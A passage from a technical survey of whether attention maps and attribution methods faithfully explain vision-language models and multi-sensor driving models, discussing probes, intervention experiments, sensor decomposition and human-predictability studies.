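Other signals inside the model may flag errors better than attention maps do. Mann and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers and predict whether its answer is right. They rated each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The table shows the results on the hardest version of POPE.

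| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention maps predict correctness better when a classifier can learn what to look for. A probe that received LLaVA-1.5's maps from all 32 layers, 18,432 numbers per answer, reached 0.725. The maps were averaged over the 32 heads in each layer, so the probe could not use differences between heads. The maps therefore contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but a person could not see it by checking whether a spot is compact.

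The hidden-state probe's lead also depends on the layer, model and benchmark. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer reached only 0.620, worse than the attention probe. On VQA 2.0, PaliGemma's own probability for its answer was a better guide (0.892) than the probe (0.795). Across four benchmarks and three models, the probe outperformed the model's probability in 7 of 12 comparisons.

A probe could warn an engineer that a particular answer is likely to be wrong, which a heat map apparently cannot do. But the probe does not explain the answer, because it produces only a single number that does not show what the model relied on. The hidden-state units that a probe uses are also not necessarily the ones that determine the answer. When Mann and colleagues switched off the ten units that best predicted correctness, PaliGemma's accuracy fell by 0.7 points and Qwen2-VL's did not change. Switching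 off five such units in LLaVA-1.5 lowered its accuracy by 2 points on 200 questions, a difference of four answers.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations on the same 3,090 questions. It is a companion paper from an overlapping group, so it does not confirm the result independently. The two papers differ on one figure, PaliGemma's probe score on the 90 open-ended questions, which is 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other. All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Attention might be more closely related to correctness in larger, newer models, which these experiments did not test.

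### Attending to the evidence and still getting it wrong

Entropy and cluster counts don't measure where attention goes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, using questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. Most of the questions are about text in photographs, documents, receipts or infographics. For each layer, the researchers divided the average attention per token inside the boxes by the average over the whole input, and did the same for the rest of the image. A value of 0.6 means that tokens in that region get, on average, 60% as much attention as the average input token.

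In the deeper layers of LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma models, patches inside the boxes received much more attention than patches outside, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often perceive the right evidence but fail to use it.

These studies compare averages, which do not show how often wrong answers come with strong attention to the evidence. A few such answers with very strong attention could raise the average for all wrong answers. Mann and colleagues come closest to measuring the frequency. They examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's errors on POPE and found a compact attention map on the relevant object in about 15%. That sample is small, and the questions are of a different kind from those in the other studies.

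"Perceive" is also too strong a word for what was measured. A model may attend to the right place on a receipt and still misread an 8 as a 3, as with the changed colours in Lv and colleagues' photographs.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of unused information by showing the model its own attention. They used 100 examples to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the human boxes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, these were four layers between 14 and 19, where a patch inside a box had a 92% chance of receiving more attention than one outside. For each new question, they averaged the attention of the chosen layers. Any patch with more than ten times the attention of all its neighbours got their average instead, which should remove many sinks. After smoothing the map, they changed the brightness of each pixel to

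new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel

where e is the attention at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most attended areas keep their full brightness and the least attended lose half of it. The model then answers the question from the altered image.

Darkening everything outside the places that received attention raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight VLMs. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which went from 38.5% to 49.6%. If attention had fallen on the wrong places, the darkening should have made the answers worse.

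Extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, therefore does not show that it had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained an average of 5.5 points.

The altered image also came with a new prompt, with instructions to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Those instructions alone could produce more exact matches in tasks where the answer is printed in the image. A separate prompt to focus on the relevant evidence changed the results by less than one point, but it did not include an instruction to copy words from the picture. Running the new prompt on the unaltered image, and on one with a random region highlighted, would show how much of the gain came from the attention.

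### When stored knowledge and the image disagree

In one error from Liu and colleagues' study, involving a Logitech product, the model attended to the relevant text but answered with "nano receiver", a phrase not in the image. They suspect a language prior, a tendency to answer from text patterns and stored knowledge without using the image, since "Logitech" and "nano receiver" probably often occur together in the training data. An attention map cannot confirm this. Doing so requires intervening on the part of the model that supplies the stored knowledge.

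Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, carried out such interventions on five VLMs with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each. A model needs the image to answer "What color is this strawberry here?" (blue) and stored knowledge to answer "What color is a strawberry usually?" (red). They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly.

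To find the responsible heads, they ran a model on both questions and copied one head's output at the last token from one run into the other. They measured the effect by the gap Δ between the scores for "red" and "blue":

restoration = (Δ after copying − Δ before) / (Δ in the other run − Δ before)

Suppose red leads by 3 when the question is about strawberries in general, and blue leads by 5 when it is about this strawberry. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first cuts red's lead to 1, the restoration is (1 − 3) / (−5 − 3), or 0.25, so that head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the runs.

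Most heads had almost no effect. Only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out, mostly in the second half of the network, and some of those worked against the change. Depending on the model, 8 to 24 heads promoted the change. When Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour changed.

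When a model answered "red", it usually had "blue" available too. The researchers removed only the attention heads that brought in stored knowledge, leaving the image processing unchanged, and the model then gave the answer based on the image. This is good evidence that a model can extract the correct information from the right region of an image and then override it.

The override was the correct response here, because the question asked for it. The experiment reveals a mechanism that could cause errors like the Logitech one, but doesn't show that it caused that error. The heads might also respond to the word "usually" rather than to a conflict between image and memory. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the image, and found a second set of heads that strongly overlapped with the first. Switching off this second set changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers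 about the visible colour, so the image's advantage is smaller than the main result suggests.

The mechanism extends beyond colour. For odd scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same search found most of the same heads. Switching off the promoting group changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on stored knowledge, compared with 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. These figures come from only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

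An attention map might not show whether the model relied on the image or on stored knowledge. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, the important heads gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points less of their attention when the question called for stored knowledge. A heat map that rescales its colours for each picture would hide even that drop. In PaliGemma, the heads kept between half and nine tenths of their attention on the image for both questions, but the content they took from it changed. Lietzow and colleagues measured the total attention to the image, not where in the image it fell, but both questions concern the same strawberry, so the two maps would probably look alike.

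In these experiments, the image usually outweighed language priors. When asked for the usual colour of a wrongly coloured object, the five models gave it only 18% to 56% of the time, and mostly named the colour in the image. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a similar effect with the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding a picture that suggested the sun lowered "moon" to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%. A colour that covers a whole object is hard to miss, so the image may have less influence when the evidence is a line of small print.

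*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines the opposite mistake, in which a model answers a question about the image from stored knowledge. In nine VLMs, replacing the hidden states of all tokens at one layer moved 60% to 84% of outputs from the visual answer to the one expected from stored knowledge. Replacing only the text tokens' hidden states moved at most 2%. In three larger models, replacing only the image tokens' hidden states had the full effect. The decisive information at that layer was therefore still in the image tokens' hidden states, and attention weights do not show what those states contain. But the intervention never moved an answer toward the image, so it does not show that the correct visual answer was available whenever a model got the question wrong.

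### Training attention toward marked regions

Some researchers train the model to attend to the evidence, aiming to make good maps and good answers coincide. The model might come to depend on the marked region, so that a map highlighting it would be faithful. Or training might change only the map, making it more plausible but no more faithful. In their experiments with sinks, Zhang and colleagues moved the brightest spot onto the right object with almost no change in the answers, which shows that the second outcome is possible.

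Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for its heat maps. They do not use plain attention weights. Their map gives image patch p the value

cₚ = Σ α (W hₚ) · u

where the sum covers all heads and layers. The attention weight α multiplies W hₚ, the content that a head takes from the patch, and u is the direction in the hidden state that raises the score of the answer word. The map thus shows how much each patch adds directly to that score, with negative amounts set to zero. To include evidence that passes through the reasoning trace, they multiply the attention from the trace to the image by the attention from the answer to the trace.

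The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box a person drew around the evidence. If 30% of the map is inside, the model receives 0.3, in addition to 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. For each of about 8,000 questions, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. Unlike the reward in DLR, which required a correct answer, this one applies even when the answer is wrong.

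After training, the brightest point of the map fell inside the box for 38.6% of test questions, up from 24.5%. The same training without the map reward reached 32.6%, so much of the improvement came from other parts of the training. Twelve volunteers rated the maps for ten examples at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the original model. Both results measure the maps' plausibility rather than whether they faithfully show how the model reached its answers.

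Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was also 1.5 points higher with the map reward than without it, although more than half of that gain came from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out. Stronger evidence comes from a version of the model that received the map reward but no reward for correct answers. It still scored about 0.9 points higher on average than the version trained without the map reward. Training that changed only the map would not be expected to raise accuracy, so the reward probably altered how the model used the image.

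Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on their maps, with good results, but only on a smaller model that had not received the training. A map can be faithful before anyone rewards it and become less so afterwards, because the model may find ways to earn the reward that have little to do with its answer. Their only direct test of the trained model's reliance on the marked region added noise to parts of the image. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost. (The column headings in the published table seem to be out of order, since as printed, stronger noise would do less harm. The figures here assume the order that makes sense.)

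| Noise | Where | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Marked region | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Moderate | Rest of the image | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Strong | Marked region | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Strong | Rest of the image | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The trained model depended more on the marked region, as it should if the map is faithful. The paper also reports that the model became less sensitive to noise elsewhere, but from the figures it appears that it did not. The original model had received neither the map reward nor the other training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward.

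Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did test their maps after training. They worked with image classifiers and agents that play the video game Doom, not with multimodal models. During training, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each image and compared it with an outline of the object. The training loss was

classification error + λ(β − α)

where α is the map's average value inside the outline, β is its average outside, and λ sets how much the map counts. A map that averages 0.6 on the object and 0.2 elsewhere lowers the loss by 0.4λ.

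They compared the result with a classifier trained with rough regions from CLIP instead of exact outlines. Their maps overlapped the true outlines by 34% to 81%, depending on the network and dataset, compared with 2% to 13% for the CLIP-guided maps. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower in the removal test and 35% higher in the insertion test, so the pixels their maps marked influenced the prediction much more. Accuracy was about the same as with CLIP guidance.

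These tests support the view that training can make a map more faithful, but they are easy to pass for the same reason as the masking test on V\* Bench. Each image, whether of a flower, a pet or an ultrasound scan, has one main region of interest, so any map that outlines that region will do well. The game agents are more like a driving model, but Hundal and colleagues did not run removal tests on them, and the agents' scores did not improve reliably.

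A harder test would use a model that has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as the driving network that brakes whenever a light on its dashboard comes on. Suppose an engineer trains the network's attention toward pedestrians. If the training works, the car will brake for a pedestrian even when the light is off. If the training changes only the attention map, the car will still brake only when the light is on, and the engineer will have lost the one visible sign of the fault.

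## Can a fused decision be divided among the sensors?

The network that brakes for a dashboard light uses only camera data, so an engineer who suspects a fault knows which kind of data to examine. A car with cameras, LiDAR and radar is harder to diagnose. If it brakes on an empty road, a reflection may have misled the radar or a shadow may have misled the camera, and the other sensors may have supported the mistake or counted against it. A heat map of the merged data can't show which of these happened. Some methods divide a decision among the sensors, but part of that division always depends on a convention.

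### One pedestrian in a shared grid

Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead of the car. LiDAR and radar measure the pedestrian's distance, so their returns fall directly into cells of the bird's-eye-view grid. These cells are 12.5 cm wide in the driving model from *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The camera doesn't measure distance, so the model has to estimate the distance before placing the pedestrian's colour and outline on the grid.

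BEVFusion estimates a probability for each possible depth and spreads the camera features accordingly. If it assigns 0.6 to 20 metres, 0.3 to 22 and 0.1 to 25, the camera features for one pedestrian are placed at three points on the grid. *MaskFuser* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses attention for the same step, so the grid cells along each line of sight take features from the matching column of the image. With either method, a heat map can show a streak behind the pedestrian, which a viewer may mistake for a second object.

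The main model that Park and colleagues study then merges the sensors' features by placing the camera and radar features side by side and applying a convolution. Each new number is a weighted sum of both sensors' numbers from a cell and its neighbours. If the camera contributes 0.4 and the radar 0.5, the next layer receives 0.9, and it would receive the same 0.9 if the two amounts were swapped. A bright cell on the map therefore marks a location without showing how much each sensor contributed.

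The attention map may not even identify the place correctly. Sensors record at slightly different moments, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 75 cm in 50 milliseconds. Without correction, the pedestrian's colour could end up six cells away from the pedestrian's shape. A camera mounted one degree off shifts the pedestrian by another 35 cm at this distance.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, measured how a small misalignment between two sets of features affects driving. Their model uses only cameras, but for each cell of the image it merges features from a VLM with features from a network that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Shifting the VLM's features by one column lowered the driving score from 88.3 to 85.7 on recorded scenes, and from 31.8 to 27.6 on a harder test that includes starts away from the recorded path. Small errors in camera calibration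 lowered the score by about a point or less. The team did not test errors in timing.

Mismatches between real sensors can reduce performance more. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading fusion models by 5 to 16 percentage points when the models label every point of a scene. Adding a damaged sensor can even give worse results than using one working sensor alone.

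Many models also use past frames. The reconstruction network in *VLG-Drive* receives images from three moments, and Prasad and colleagues gave Alpamayo-R1 four frames half a second apart. Such a model may therefore still have evidence of a pedestrian who has since walked behind a van. A heat map drawn over the current image would highlight the van. Erasing the pedestrian from the current frame would change nothing, because the evidence is in the earlier frames.

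### Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition

Park and colleagues try to trace a fused decision back to individual sensors using Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition. A linear network, which only adds its inputs and multiplies them by constants, can process each sensor's data separately and add up the results. Real networks are not linear, so the method builds a linear copy that gives the same output for the given scene.

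In the first pass, the original network runs on all the sensors. The network is nonlinear mainly because of its activation functions, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For every unit, the method records the ratio of output to input, which for ReLU is 1 if the input was positive and 0 if it was negative. Some normalisation layers also divide by a spread that depends on all the sensors together, so the method records the variance they use to calculate it.

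In the second pass, the recorded ratios and variances take the place of these steps. The network is now linear, and its output splits exactly:

output = camera part + radar part + bias part

The camera part is what the camera's features produce when the radar's are zero, and the radar part is what the radar's features produce when the camera's are zero. The bias part is what the network's internal constants produce when both are zero. This division takes two passes for any number of sensors, whereas exact Shapley values take eight runs for three sensors, and the number of runs doubles with each additional sensor.

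The result is a separate map for each sensor. In one published example, the radar map clearly shows a vehicle that barely appears in the camera map. The maps can also show negative values where a sensor counted against a detection. If the maps are faithful, they are far more useful than a single bright cell to the engineer whose car braked on an empty road.

Park and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, with models that mark the grid cells occupied by vehicles. They replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene, kept the other's, and correlated each sensor's part of the decision with its original version. They still used the ratios and variances recorded from the original scene.

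| Sensors | Data replaced | Correlation of camera part | Correlation of radar or LiDAR part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Radar | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Camera and radar | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The part belonging to the unchanged sensor stayed the same every time, as it did in a model with all three sensors. The part belonging to the replaced sensor changed almost completely in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the camera part in the LiDAR model still correlated at 0.44 with its original after the method received pictures of a different place. This may be because the recorded ratios still let signals through mainly where the original scene had vehicles, so even an unrelated picture produces a similar map.

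The paper also compares the method with SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. The camera's SHAP values correlated with their originals at only 0.69 when the researchers replaced the radar data, and at 0.71 when they replaced the LiDAR data. When they combined the two methods, using SHAP only to share out the bias part, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues count the higher figures as an improvement. But if two sensors interact, the camera's contribution should change when the radar data change. A blurred shape in the camera image may matter much more when the radar also detects something there. The lower correlation for SHAP may partly reflect real interactions that the decomposition hides.

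### What a correlation of 1.00 shows

The scores are perfect because, once the ratios and variances are fixed, the camera part depends only on the camera data, so replacing the radar data cannot change it. An untrained network would also score 1.00, as would one with arbitrary ratios in place of the recorded ones. The test confirms that the method separates the sensors, but not that the parts match what each sensor did in the original network.

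Suppose a single unit receives 2 from the camera, 2 from the radar and −3 from a constant. The sum is 1, so the unit is on, and the decomposition passes these three parts on unchanged. With the camera alone, the network would have computed 2 − 3 = −1, and the unit would have been off. The unit responds only when both sensors detect something, but the camera part of 2 looks like a contribution that the camera made by itself.

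The opposite error is also possible. If a unit receives 1 from the radar and −2 from the camera, the sum is negative and the unit is off. Its recorded ratio is 0, so the radar part is also 0. The radar map therefore shows nothing there, even though the radar detected something that the camera evidence outweighed.

Testing faithfulness requires comparing the parts with the behaviour of the unmodified network. For example, if the radar part accounts for most of a detection, the detection should usually disappear when the radar data are replaced with data from an empty road, although the network may still be able to detect the object using another sensor.

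Park and colleagues warn against comparing the fusion model with a separate model trained on the camera alone. If the fusion model detects a car that the camera-only model misses, this doesn't show that the radar detected it. The two models learned from different inputs, and the fusion model may use the camera data differently.

### Evidence that belongs to no sensor

The bias part can detect vehicles even though it is computed from the network's constants, with every sensor set to zero. Park and colleagues trace this mainly to the recorded ratios, which preserve the pattern of units that the sensors switched on in the first pass. The bias part therefore contains information from the sensors, including the results of their interactions, that is not attributed to any of them.

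The paper tries several rules for dividing the bias part among the sensors at the normalisation layers. All the rules keep the total the same but give different maps. When the radar data was replaced, the correlation between the radar part before and after the change ranged from 0.05 to 0.50, depending on the rule. The researchers prefer the rule that separates the sensors best, which is a reasonable aim for a tool but doesn't show that this division is the true one.

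Attention makes the problem worse because it multiplies quantities that can come from different sensors. The product of a radar query and a camera key depends on both sensors, as does the product of a radar-dependent weight and a camera value. When Park and colleagues applied their method to CRN, a camera-and-radar model with attention, they put all these mixed products into the bias part. The camera and radar parts still separated well, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.16 for the replaced sensor and 1.00 for the other. But the researchers acknowledge that the mixed terms "cannot be fully assigned to a single modality".

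In the smallest possible example, the camera supplies one number, 2, the radar supplies another, 3, and the model multiplies them to output 6. Common rules divide this output as follows.

| Rule | Camera | Radar | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one sensor and measure the loss | 6 | 6 | – |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Treat the radar's number as a fixed weight | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the camera's number as a fixed weight | 0 | 6 | 0 |
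| Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose a model multiplies the camera's number, 2, by the radar's number, 3, to get 6. Removing either sensor lowers the output to 0, so the two losses add up to 12, twice the output. Shapley values average each sensor's contribution over both orders of adding them. The sensor added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so each gets 3. If the radar's number is instead treated as a fixed weight, the camera gets all 6. Older relevance rules for transformers treat attention weights as fixed, but AttnLRP does not.

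No measurement can decide between these answers. An experimenter can run the model with both sensors, with either one, or with neither, and will get 6, 0, 0 and 0. Every rule in the table is consistent with those four results. (The interaction formula gives 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, so the whole output is synergy.)

Shapley values, like interaction scores, depend on the value substituted for a missing sensor. If a missing radar is set to 1 instead of 0, the camera alone gives an output of 2. The Shapley values are then 4 for the camera and 2 for the radar, although the model and the scene are the same.

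The division is arbitrary only for the part of a decision in which the sensors interact. If the model added the two numbers, the output would be 5, and all the rules would give 2 to the camera and 3 to the radar, as long as a missing sensor counts as 0. An engineer can also ask a question that needs no division, such as whether the car would have braked if the radar had detected nothing. That question has a definite answer once the engineer specifies what the radar would have reported instead.

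### How driving papers use attention maps

Papers on driving models often present attention maps as evidence that a model works sensibly. A typical example is *MaskFuser* (2024), which converts camera and LiDAR features into 174 tokens, 110 for the image and 64 for the LiDAR grid, and processes them together in one transformer. Duan and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads and overlaid the result on both views. They point out a highlight on a traffic light, a slanted band on a curve and a straight band along an open road, and argue that these patterns resemble what human drivers attend to.

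That argument rests on plausibility. The two maps sometimes highlighted different places, which Duan and colleagues took as a sign that the views complement each other. They also count sensible highlights in both views as a success, so it is unclear what pattern would have counted against the model.

The grid map also does not isolate the LiDAR's contribution, because *MaskFuser* mixes camera features with the LiDAR features before it forms the tokens. The content of a bright grid token may therefore come from the camera. Each grid token also covers a square about four metres wide.

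Duan and colleagues tested the model with simulated sensor damage by hiding a share of the features from both sensors. The driving score fell from 49.1 with nothing hidden to 30.0, 12.6 and 6.7 with 25%, 50% and 75% hidden. *MaskFuser* drove better than the earlier models in these tests, but the tests did not measure whether the attention maps were right.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can mislead even the researchers who made it. They trained a camera-only model to choose actions and select reasons from a fixed list, and they explain its choices with Grad-CAM, the older gradient method, rather than attention weights. In one rainy scene, the model correctly reported an obstacle on the left and the map highlighted it, but the model chose to turn left.

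Hosseini Azad and colleagues conclude that the model focused on the obstacle and still made the wrong decision, but they computed the map from an equal mixture of the action scores and the reason scores. The highlight may have come entirely from the reason "obstacles on the left lane", while the choice to turn left depended on something else. A separate map for the action would have been a better test of their conclusion.

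### Tests on driving models that plan a path

*VLG-Drive* is one of the few driving papers to test its attention map by intervention. The planner applies cross-attention to the merged cells to choose a path. Cells along the car's reference path made up 2.2% of the grid but received 12.9% of the planner's attention. When commanded to turn left, the planner attended more to the front-left camera (36.9%) than to the front-right one (23.6%), and the order reversed when it was commanded to turn right.

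To find out whether these cells mattered, the researchers replaced the contents of the 5% of cells that received the most attention with the average content of the same camera's cells. The planned path moved by 72 cm on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved it by 7 cm, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved it by less than a millimetre. The test covered only a dozen scenes, chosen to include different commands and levels of difficulty, but the difference is large and is good evidence that this planner's attention shows which places the path depends on.

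It does not show which of the two sources mattered at those places. Each cell holds the sum

merged cell = geometry + update(geometry, VLM)

where the update is a small network that receives both. Replacing the merged cell removes the geometry, the VLM's contribution and their interaction at once.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues approached that question by training a second planner on the geometry alone. On the displaced starts in the harder test, the full model scored 3.2 points higher than this planner for staying on the drivable road and almost the same for avoiding collisions. They conclude that the VLM helps the car stay on the road, while geometry already supports collision avoidance. This is a fair account of what the VLM adds to the design, but Park and colleagues' objection applies if it is used to explain the full model's decisions, because a planner trained without the VLM may have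 learned to use the geometry differently.

Many recent driving models also receive text. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies Impromptu-VLA, which plans from one front camera image and a written record of the car's state over the past three seconds. A car that has been travelling straight at a steady speed will probably continue to do so, and a model can predict this from the record alone. An attention map would still highlight some part of the image, even if the image had no effect on the prediction.

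He and colleagues replaced the image with noise, removed it altogether, discarded image tokens or shuffled them. The model's dependence on the image varied with the kind of damage and the kind of test. Some damage barely changed the driving, while some rearrangements strongly affected safety. They found that tests on recorded drives, where the model's choices don't affect what happens next, can give different results from tests in a simulator that reacts to the car.

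Blocking the inputs in every combination gives a fuller view. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) does this for three inputs: the camera images, the car's past movement and the model's written reasoning. This produces the eight combinations needed to calculate Shapley values. In the scene it examines, the car accelerates through a green light. Removing the reasoning barely changed the path planned by either of two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. Inserting five alternative lines of reasoning also made little difference when the images were present.

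This suggests that the path came mainly from the images, but one easy scene can't establish a general rule, because the written reasoning may add nothing when the light is green and the road is open.

Manalu and colleagues, who erase objects from the camera frames, studied more varied cases with four driving models and two benchmarks. They found only a weak connection between the models' reasoning and their actions. They also compared each model's response to an erased object with its response to blank camera frames, which helps to interpret a small effect. If erasing a pedestrian moves the path by 20 cm, the pedestrian was a major influence in a model whose path moves by 30 cm when the frames are blank, but a minor one in a model whose path moves by five metres.

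An intervention must also reach the part of the model it is supposed to test. When Prasad and colleagues raised Alpamayo-R1's attention to the vehicle ahead, its path changed but its written reasoning stayed the same. They checked each step of the calculation and found that the increase had applied only to the part that plans the path. The software computed attention for the text with a different routine, which the increase did not affect. The result therefore does not show whether the written reasoning depends on attention to that vehicle.

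### Does the attention follow the working sensor?

If the weights on the sensors show which one a decision relies on, they should shift when a sensor fails. Tao and colleagues report such a shift in a simulated car with a camera and a LiDAR. According to them, the weights in existing fusion models depend on the content of the features and not on the condition of the sensor. They therefore built a model that estimates how unreliable each cell of each sensor's data is, and weights the cell by

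weight = trust × exp(−ηV)

V is a cell's estimated unreliability, η is a learned constant, and trust is a single number for each sensor that falls as the sensor becomes less reliable than the other. If η and trust are both 0.5, a cell with an unreliability of 1 gets a weight of 0.30, and one with an unreliability of 6 gets 0.02. The model multiplies the cell's features by this weight before it merges the sensors.

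The researchers then damaged up to 90% of a sensor's data and recorded the average weights.

| Damaged sensor | Camera weight, before and after | LiDAR weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.25 → 0.01 |
| Camera | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.34 |

When either sensor failed, the weights moved toward the working one, but much less when the camera failed than when the LiDAR did. With 90% of its data damaged, the camera still had a higher weight than the intact LiDAR. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight kept rising because the LiDAR's estimated unreliability rose faster than the camera's. Someone who used the weights to judge the condition of the sensors would have concluded that the camera was working well.

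Even the correct shifts are not evidence about attention in general, because the researchers trained the model to make them. During training, they damaged the data and recorded where. They trained the unreliability estimates to rise with the recorded damage, by a factor of about 20 for a completely destroyed camera pixel. They also trained the two trust values to stay near 0.5 when nothing was wrong, so equal trust on a clear day does not show that the car needs both sensors equally.

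The training did not cover every fault equally well. A shift in the camera's colours barely changed the estimated unreliability, so it would not show in the weights. The shift may also have had little effect on the driving, but Tao and colleagues did not test the driving with that fault alone.

The weights affect the driving. With both sensors damaged, the model reached a driving score of 38.2, compared with 24.5 for TransFuser, an earlier model that fuses the sensors by ordinary cross-attention. With about half the data damaged, switching the weights off raised the typical error in the planned path from about 0.3 to 1.3 metres. Since the weights directly scale what each sensor passes on, they are a better guide to its influence than weights from deep inside a transformer. But later layers can still amplify a weak signal or suppress a strong one.

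### What a missing sensor reveals

Engineers also test fusion models by switching a sensor off. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports an average detection precision of 0.674 with camera and LiDAR and 0.645 with LiDAR alone, a drop of only about 4%. But the LiDAR may be able to replace camera evidence that the model uses when it has both sensors, so the drop doesn't measure the camera's share of each detection.

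The model in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without the cameras and 79.7% without the LiDAR. The two losses, 12.1% and 20.3%, add up to about a third of the score, and either sensor alone can supply the remaining two thirds. In the multiplication example, the losses added up to twice the output. Losses from removing sensors one at a time add up to the whole only if the sensors contribute independently, or if redundancy and synergy happen to cancel out.

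The result also depends on how the model responds to missing data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) reports that in models that join the features and apply a convolution, replacing the LiDAR features with zeros severely shifts the input to the next layers. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of LiDAR evidence.

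*MambaFusion* avoids much of this by randomly switching sensors off during training, so the model has already processed inputs with sensors missing. But this also trains the model to work without each sensor, so the test no longer describes a model trained in the ordinary way. Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition uses fixed ratios to prevent the zeros from disturbing later layers, but its linear copy does not behave as the real network would with a sensor missing.

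Replacing a sensor's data with real data from another scene avoids the unnatural zeros and would allow a stricter test of whether attention follows the working sensor. Suppose the LiDAR gradually fails and the attention weights shift to the camera. At each stage, an engineer could replace the camera image with one from a different road and measure how far the planned path moves, then do the same with the LiDAR data. If the weights are faithful, the path should become more sensitive to the camera and less sensitive to the LiDAR as the weights shift. Mismatched scenes would also be unusual inputs, but they would be equally unusual at every stage, so the trend would still be informative.

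## Do attention maps help people understand and predict a model?

If a car's planned path becomes more sensitive to the camera as the attention weights shift toward the camera, the weights reflect how much the model relies on it. A map of those weights can still be useless to a person who cannot tell from it what the car will do next. Claims that a map is "human-interpretable" often rest on people reporting that they like, understand or trust it, but people can report the same things about a plausible but false map.

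Researchers can show people an attention map and score how well they predict the model's next answer or pick out its mistakes. They can also check whether the map leads people to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In each case, they should compare the results with those of people who did not see the map.

### Predicting what the model will answer

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict a model that answered questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 images with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others guessed its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice, and only the last 50 counted.

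Workers who learned the model's result after each practice image predicted its successes and failures with about 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for workers without feedback and 58% for always guessing that the model was right. Feedback also raised accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer from 21% to 51%. The workers had noticed, for example, that the model answered "no" to "Is it raining?" almost regardless of the picture.

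Explanations made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The researchers tested the model's attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a chart of its confidence. Because the workers were spread over many conditions, the researchers could have missed a small benefit from explanations, but they easily detected the benefit of feedback. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

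The Grad-CAM maps did contain relevant information. A small network that received the question and the map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. The network had far more training examples than the workers. Mann and colleagues' probe also found information about errors in LLaVA-1.5's attention maps that a person could not see.

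### Telling right answers from wrong ones

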